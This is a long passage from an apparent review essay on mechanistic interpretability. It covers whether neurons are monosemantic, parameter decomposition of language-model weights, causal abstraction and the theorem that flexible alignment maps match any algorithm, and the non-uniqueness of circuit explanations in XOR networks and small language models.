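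The team first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which parts drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

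AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the alternative was random text. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that left out tornadoes would score almost as well. A harder test replaced the neuron's activation on each token with a predicted value. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

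Of these results, the one about modes is the most relevant to the choice of parts because it concerns how the rest of the network uses a neuron. Good descriptions are mainly a convenience. Heap and colleagues got high explanation scores from autoencoders trained on random networks, even though the items stood for nothing the networks had learned.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most studies describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) separates this from explaining what the neuron's activity does to the model's output, and the two can differ. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the effect on output by using the Jacobian lens to find the words that this vector promotes.

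One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs suggest two unrelated functions, even though it adds the same thing each time. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

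That figure is so low partly because a neuron has a fixed output vector and can't write "John" in one context and "Paris" in another unless the two lie at opposite ends of the same line. Shone and Dunlap also found that this vector rarely combines unrelated concepts, at least among concepts the lens can translate into words. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. So a neuron isn't the unit in which the model stores a fact, even if it is a good unit for describing what the model adds to the stream.

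Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results make neurons attractive because using them requires no additional training. But the results have no bearing on whether neurons are the network's parts, since the "giraffe" item would pass the same tests.

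### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Whether 90% of poles have one job depends on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: a unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect a concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. The "John" neuron fails the first of these and arguably passes the fourth. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. The researcher chooses how much of this weak activity to count, and Cammarata says his percentage depends on that choice. He argues that the percentage isn't important and that what matters is why things share a neuron. That is a fair answer if the question is whether superposition causes the sharing. But someone who hopes to understand a network from short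 descriptions needs the percentage, measured at a threshold below which the remaining activity can safely be ignored.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how much activity that threshold leaves. Tigges and colleagues had tested a single model. inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the figure falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But they needed a larger number:

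| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Goodfire figure of 7.8% also leaves out the model's "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

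The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in an expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed, so the result may not apply there.

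None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one job, because a bigger model can use more neurons and each can still be clear. It is also consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, which preserve one choice between two verbs, whereas the neurons inneratom-ai counted preserve the model's predictions as a whole. But it limits how far a list of neurons could serve as an explanation, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token.

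The choice of texts could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire teams used and suggests trying harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so an explanation should at least predict more than a person could guess from reading the prompt. The 95% and 73% figures don't show whether the explanations can do this, because both concern a neuron's activity rather than what the model then does.

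Correct descriptions of every neuron can also fail to explain the network. Each MLP neuron in the "pizza" network has a short, accurate description, but none of these descriptions shows that the layer doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues had to consider all the neurons together to show that. Tigges and colleagues begin to address this problem by studying how neurons feed one another, but the modes still describe one neuron at a time.

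In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), independent researcher Linda Linsefors says she thinks transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This would explain much of the evidence above. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also notes that when researchers took apart the weights of a small language model, they found fewer working pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons.

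### Taking the weights apart

Those pieces come from parameter decomposition, a method for finding a network's parts in its weights. Lee Sharkey discussed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) later set three conditions. The pieces must add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

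In the pentagon network, the matrix *W* has two rows and five columns, so a standard factorisation gives two pieces, neither of which corresponds to a feature. Parameter decomposition may use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Five is the natural number here, with each piece containing one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere, because an input with only feature 1 active needs only the first column. The 2025 methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models with superposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that its method did so more accurately than the attribution-based version.

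Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Four of the eight researchers are at Goodfire, including the lead author, the same Lucius Bushnaq who thought of the giraffes. They write each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each piece reads one direction, *V*, and writes another, *U*, and Δ is a small remainder. Neurons are a special case, since a neuron also reads one direction through its input weights and writes another through its output weights. The method could therefore return the neurons if they were the right pieces, but it can also return pieces that spread over several neurons or attention heads.

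A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply every piece by some number between its *g* and 1, so they leave important pieces alone and may weaken unimportant ones by any amount. They penalise the decomposition in five ways:

- when the output changes under randomly chosen weakenings;
- when it changes under weakenings chosen by an adversary to do as much harm as possible;
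- when many pieces are important at once;
- when a piece is important on many tokens;
- when the remainder Δ is large.

It must be possible to weaken the unimportant pieces in any combination without changing the output. Suppose piece A adds 1 to an output and piece B subtracts 1. A laxer test would call both unimportant because removing them together changes nothing. Here both count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. The same requirement should rule out "giraffe" and "elephant" as pieces. If the decomposition split the drawing network's fifty variables into overlapping animal pieces, the elephant piece would be unimportant when the network draws a giraffe, but leaving it at full strength would add to the giraffe's size and spoil the drawing.

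In tests, the method used about 6,500–7,000 pieces whether it was given half, one, two or four times the usual number. The number of features that transcoders used, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. This matters for the choice of parts because one of the main reasons for doubting that learned features are the network's own was that their number depended on the dictionary size chosen.

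### What the pieces explain, and what they miss

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition split its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 working pieces, of which 205 were important at a typical token. The MLPs alone have 12,288 neurons, which is more than the number of pieces, so Linsefors, one of the paper's authors, is right about the count. Many pieces were easy to interpret. Those in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which supports Sharkey and colleagues' doubt that single heads are natural parts. Neurons can't serve as the parts of attention layers, because they exist only in the MLPs.

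One edit suggests that the pieces do what they seem to do. One piece is active on the eyes of emoticons. Changing the direction it writes so that it promotes the letter "o" made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, with little effect on other text.

The most instructive case is "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895. They form two pathways, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that predicts a pronoun after a verb like "lost". But when an adversary chose how far to weaken the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 pieces was much more robust, at 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the network that would produce something else. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most published circuits, because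 researchers usually test them without an adversary. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits had no such test either. However, an adversary can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, and Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness isn't desirable, so how much robustness to require is a choice.

Their decomposition is far from completely robust anyway. The strongest adversary raised the KL divergence from the original output, which is zero when two sets of predictions match, to about 40. Setting every weight matrix to zero raises it to about 67. Even without an adversary, the pieces perform noticeably worse than the original model, whose loss was 2.71. All the pieces together, without the remainder, gave a loss of 2.72, which the original had reached after 82% of its training. With random weakening the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of training, and with only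 the most important pieces it was 3.02, equivalent to 8%. On this scale, the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues call modest looks less modest. In the small model, a rise of that size would be equivalent to losing between 18% and 73% of training, though the two models are too different for a closer estimate.

The count of pieces may also be too low, and this possibility weakens the argument that having fewer pieces than neurons means the neurons have no superposition. In one theoretical example, 64 separate circuits share neurons so that groups of eight add up to a single piece of the permitted form. Requiring that few pieces be important at once does not favor splitting these groups into their separate circuits. The penalty on frequently used pieces is meant to help, but the researchers saw signs that some of their pieces still had two unrelated functions.

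Even the right pieces might not make the weights readable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note that all parts of a transformer communicate through the same narrow residual stream. Two parts that are never active on the same text can therefore have a large weight between them, suggesting a connection that in fact plays no useful role. Researchers within Anthropic and within Goodfire have also differed in how they describe neurons. Turner and colleagues, at Anthropic, described them as polysemantic three months before Shone and Dunlap's posts appeared on another Anthropic site. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the weight decomposition, from May 2026, lists neurons among the parts that often lack a clean role.

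In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader pointed out what may be the method's deepest limit. It finds parts by testing when the network can do without them, but the circuits people most want to find, such as those behind a deceptive character, might be active on a large share of tokens. Someone replied that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if every token used all of them, but expected it to work if the circuits were inactive some of the time. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network would be a hard case, because it uses all five of its frequencies on every input.

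## When does an algorithm count as a description of a network?

Even a correct list of a network's parts doesn't specify which algorithm they carry out together, so researchers usually have to propose one and check whether the network follows it. Under a standard called causal abstraction, the algorithm must predict both the network's ordinary outputs and what the network does when researchers change its internal activations.

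### Intervening and translating

*Causal Abstraction* describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules. The network is the low-level model *L*, whose variables are activations, and the algorithm is the high-level model *H*, whose variables are quantities such as a running total.

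An alignment map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. In the simplest case, it gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from them, and it ignores the remaining neurons. The map also determines which intervention on the algorithm, ω(*i*), corresponds to an intervention *i* on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every *i* that has a counterpart,

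τ(result of running *L* under *i*) = result of running *H* under ω(*i*)

Under causal abstraction, an algorithm counts as a description of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Several algorithms can meet this condition for the same network if they differ in how detailed they are, which Williams and colleagues consider an advantage of causal abstraction.

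### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm first computes S = *a* + *b* and then S + *c*. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons holds S. To test this, they patch the activations of those neurons from a run on a "source" input, say (4, 5, 7), into a run on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3). Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the neurons do hold S, the patch changes S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves *c* at 3, so the network should output 12.

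An alternative algorithm computes T = *b* + *c* first, then adds *a*. If the neurons hold T, the swap changes T to 5 + 7 = 12 but leaves *a* at 1, so the network outputs 13.

Some pairs of inputs don't distinguish the two algorithms. Geiger and colleagues used (4, 5, 6) as the source, for which both algorithms predict 12. The predictions agree whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in 6.7% of pairs if all digits are equally likely.

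Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The first algorithm scores 100% if the neurons hold S and 6.7% if they hold T. But it also scores 100% if the neurons hold *a* and *b* separately, because the swap carries both numbers over and later layers add them to *c*, so the output is again 12. To rule this out, the researcher has to look for a part of the group that carries *a* alone.

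*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a perfect match between a network's representation and a variable that records whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that this representation could be broken down into representations of the two words' identities. The representation of whether two objects are equal did not break down this way. More generally, several different algorithms can match one network perfectly, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates.

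Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of a difficult test set right, and its activations partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network got 46% right, and its activations showed no such structure.

### Searching for the alignment

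Variables in a trained network rarely have their own neurons. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example where two neurons encode two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and the source input is (0, 1). A researcher who wants to change only the first input might replace the first neuron's base activation with its source activation, but the resulting activations correspond to inputs of about (0.12, 0.68), which are not valid binary inputs. If they instead undo the rotation on both sets of activations, replace the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the result corresponds to exactly (0, 1).

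In a real network, nobody knows the angle beforehand, and there may be thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm should have.
2. They rotate the activations from the base and source inputs with the same matrix.
3. They replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, and leave the others alone.
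4. They rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. They adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the output more often matches the algorithm's prediction, and repeat the process with new pairs of inputs.

The network's own weights never change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the activity in coordinates that belong to no variable as causally irrelevant. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

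The standard test case is hierarchical equality. A network receives two pairs of objects and must output yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers found no groups of neurons that held these two results in a network trained on the task, but found both after rotating the network's activation space.

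The fifth step is a reason for caution because the researcher trains the map to make the proposed algorithm succeed, and a flexible enough map might make it succeed whatever the network does.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. If researchers allow any invertible map on each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

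- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gets every answer right.

The result covers interventions that copy values from other runs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

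The proof is easier to follow for the network that adds three numbers, which has 1,000 possible inputs. The researcher gives each input a code number and chooses a map that writes the code for the whole input into every coordinate. The coordinate for S then determines S, along with *a*, *b*, *c* and everything else about the input. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the result is a mixture, with the code for (4, 5, 7) in one place and the code for (1, 2, 3) in the others. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the map can turn it back into any activation not already in use. The researcher can choose an activation for which the network outputs 12, as the first algorithm requires, or 13, as the rival requires. The same can be done for every mixture, so either algorithm can score 100%. The map is in effect a table of correct answers, and the network only has to be capable of producing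 them.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different activations, if their numbers have unlimited precision. They admit that some language models may be unable to produce every token in their vocabulary. For a task with infinitely many inputs, the construction also needs unlimited precision, which no real computer has, to fit every code into a single coordinate. More importantly, the theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it.

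Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes. They began with a small network that performed hierarchical equality almost perfectly. When they used rotations as maps, the network matched the obvious algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the intermediate results are no longer available there. With a ten-layer map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

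They then tested indirect object identification in the Pythia language models. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence had the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and it output the name that the order implied. An eight-layer map matched this algorithm almost perfectly to the model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including before the first step. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The theorem does not cover these early matches, because it assumes that the network can perform the task.

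Sutter and colleagues had less success with one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. The theorem guarantees a perfect map, but none of the maps they trained did better than about 50%. They blame the maps' limited capacity, because the first object's identity seems to be present in the activations. The algorithms they matched well all had intermediate variables with only two values. The practical danger may therefore be greatest for simple algorithms, which are also the ones interpretability researchers most often propose.

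### An older argument about rocks

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On a simple account of computation, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's successive states to the computation's successive states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on this account, nearly any physical system implements any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. Someone could label these states "read the input", "add the numbers" and "give the answer", so the rock would count as having run a program that adds numbers.

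David Chalmers replied that a system needs more than the right number of states to implement a computation. A computation's state usually has several components, such as the cells of a computer's memory. Chalmers required the system to have a separate physical part for each component, and the causal relations between those parts to mirror the computation's rules. The rules also cover states that never occurred, so an arbitrary labelling of one sequence of events doesn't show whether the rock would have followed them if its parts had been in different states.

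Causal abstraction makes similar demands, since it gives each variable its own coordinates and tests what would happen under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, one that probably also applies to earlier causal accounts of computation. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the coordinates in the theorem are separate only after the map has mixed all the neurons in a layer. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would block the construction, but it would also exclude the rotated variables in the hierarchical equality network, which most researchers regard as a genuine discovery.

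### Which maps should researchers allow?

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't store a table of answers of the kind used in the proof. This assumes that the network keeps each variable in a flat region of activation space, such as a line or a plane. That is plausible because a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can easily pick out such a region. The circles in modular addition networks fit this assumption, since a circle lies in a plane. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store the identity of each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, so one line in activation space can hold the same symbol at several positions. A linear map would miss this, and a researcher might reject the right algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.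 If that remains true, the restriction does little harm, but researchers are still assuming that the regions are flat before they examine the network.

Even a linear map can give a misleading match. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model performed the task correctly, so the map may have learned part of the task.

Researchers could instead allow maps of any kind and report how complex a map each algorithm needs. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps matched the algorithm later in training. Maps with one or two layers eventually succeeded, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. The complexity of the map therefore seems to partly reflect what the model has learned. This approach assumes that a network stores the variables it uses in a form that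 is simple to decode. It also needs a cut-off for complexity, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. The same problem arose with probing, where a powerful classifier can learn a property by itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complex probes but never agreed on one.

A third possibility is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will pass this test, because its construction requires complete knowledge of the inputs and the network. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. This suggests that the map had learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how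 different the new inputs are. The test also assumes that the network represents the variable in the same way for all inputs. If a network handled rare names differently from common ones, a correct map for common names would fail on rare ones, even though the algorithm would still be a good description of part of what the network does.

At least some linear maps have helped to predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study of language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Knowing where a model stored the relevant variables helped to predict whether it would still answer correctly after irrelevant changes to the question, such as giving the price in Turkish lira. Successful predictions on unfamiliar inputs are much better evidence that an algorithm describes a network than a high score on familiar ones.

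### Does the network use the variable?

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a map that provides perfect control over a circuit but a strange explanation of it. The circuit performs hierarchical equality with two internal units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing in the circuit uses D₁. Yet under the map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. The map treats D₁ as the result for the first pair and whether D₁ equals D₂ as the result for the second, which always gives the right value. To change the first result while keeping the second fixed, a researcher must override D₁ and also rewrite the rule for D₂. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts.

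Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit follows the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, though many people would say it doesn't really follow it. If someone cares only about one fixed set of inputs to one fixed system, the map is enough to answer every question about what would happen under the algorithm's interventions, and they don't see what more a causal explanation could offer. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because people nearly always want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. Suppose a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces now sees a pair of arrows. If the child checks each pair separately, the child only needs to recognise whether the arrows match, and the rest of the algorithm works as before. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ gives no reason to expect this, because its one-step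 rule might cover only the objects it was built for.

For explanations of this more useful kind, they want the map to pick out encodings that are "native to how the system works". They also discuss three conditions for saying an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to be wrong.

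The condition about use is the hardest to test. A researcher would normally change the state and check whether the output changes in the right way, but a flexible map can produce that change by itself, as the proof showed. Evidence of use must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the weights that read the state, which Nanda and colleagues examined in their modular addition network. This reply assumes there is a fact about which encodings a network uses, independent of the researcher's choice of map. That seems right for a unit like D₁, which nothing reads, but the assumption is harder to apply when later layers read a mixture of everything.

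The condition about error can require a researcher to prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits the network better. Suppose the network that adds three numbers works perfectly except that its neurons for S hold 17 when *a* and *b* are both 9. An algorithm that adds normally but makes an exception for 9 + 9 matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the neurons are never wrong. To say, as seems natural, that the network gets this sum wrong, a researcher has to choose ordinary addition, which is simpler but fits slightly worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may be better guides to new behaviour, which would justify the choice.

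### When the match is only partial

Real networks usually match an algorithm only approximately, and *Causal Abstraction* shows that any measure of how well they match depends on three choices: how to compare the results, which interventions to include and how often, and how to combine the trials into one number. In the 9 + 9 example, the simple algorithm gets 99% of swaps of S right if all digits are equally likely, but it fails completely if the measure is the worst case.

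Scores like this don't help much in comparing two networks. Both might match the same algorithm on 90% of trials but fail on different ones, and for most tasks nobody has a good algorithm to propose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks work the same way without saying how they work. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

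Their procedure starts by making variants of each network. They alter components that don't belong to its circuit for the task, on the assumption that the variant still follows the same algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, in both directions, and ask whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two networks work differently, the answer should always be yes. If they work in the same way, it should be yes only about half the time. With *s* the number of yes answers in *n* rounds of two comparisons, the score is

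congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

which is 0 when every answer is yes and 1 when half of them are.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore reflected the broad resemblance between the sorting algorithms, which a same-or-different test would have missed.

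Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models, across a wide range of sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they don't know why.

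An intermediate score is harder to interpret. The congruity between how GPT-2 predicts the next token and how it identifies parts of speech was 0.48 across all tokens. That is higher than the average between two sorting algorithms, though few people would say that predicting text and naming parts of speech are as alike as two ways of sorting. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Full stops and closing brackets scored higher than tokens in general, as one would expect if predicting them depends mainly on grammar.

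Comparing networks in this way doesn't avoid the triviality problem. Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two interpretations by comparing the sets of circuits that could implement them. If every alignment map counts, any circuit can implement any interpretation, and the comparison is uninformative. They acknowledge this and use linear comparisons of activations, which may miss nonlinear similarities. The procedure also requires knowing which components can be safely altered. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies, so if one of those circuits left out something important, some of the variants may no longer work the same way as the original.

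## Can evidence single out one explanation?

Sun and Toneva took their circuits from earlier studies, and other circuits might also have passed those studies' tests. They allow for this by treating an implementation as a set of circuits that share an interpretation, but that interpretation may not be unique either. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the stated criteria leave only one acceptable explanation. Researchers can read all the weights of a single network and may still end up with several accounts of how it works. This problem differs from multiple realisability, in which several systems produce one behaviour.

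### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). They have different inner variables:

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
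| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of inputs and outputs can tell the algorithms apart, because both produce the last column. Looking inside a network may not settle the matter either, because the network may contain both. Take one with four hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b),  q = ReLU(a + b − 1),  r = ReLU(a − b),  s = ReLU(b − a)

Suppose the network answers "true" when p − 2q + r + s is above 0.5. Both p − 2q and r + s equal XOR on their own. If a researcher deletes r and s, the network still gets every answer right, using OR and AND. If they delete p and q instead, it does so using the other algorithm, so each pair of neurons passes the usual test for a circuit.

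Even a single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron p has value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. We can interpret p as computing OR if we set the threshold between "off" and "on" at 0.5, or AND if we set it at 1.5.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such ambiguities in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried to explain it in two ways.

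One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations, given the gates assigned to earlier neurons. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500. In another network of the same size, one neuron counted as "not both" if the boundary between activations read as false and true was near 0, and as "neither" if it was at 0.32.

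The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took the two algorithms in the table and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' inner variables, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a connection to a working circuit often doesn't break it, so many of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with extra connections. In the network with the "not both" neuron, four out of 56 formulas for XOR matched perfectly, but all four combine OR with AND. Two of them differ only in where they put the NOTs, and the other two add a redundant step. Still, the two algorithms in the table differ in substance, and the main example matched both.

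Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over, but the effect stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the number of circuits, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations.

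Choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. A later paper by Méloux and colleagues, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), shows why with an even simpler network. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the network's single input, and the output is A OR B. Either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping them changes nothing in the network, so no reasonable preference could choose between them.

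Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the network's ordinary behavior equally well. If a researcher sets neuron A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only neuron B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving the one that includes both. In this example the researcher knows which interventions to try, but in a large network nobody knows this beforehand. Sutter and colleagues also proved that if any alignment map is allowed, even perfect scores on interchange interventions don't single out one algorithm.

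### Alternatives in language models

The problem also occurs outside toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some very different sets of connections are bound to add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer.

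In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative explanations in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. The models then usually gave the answer to the first step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

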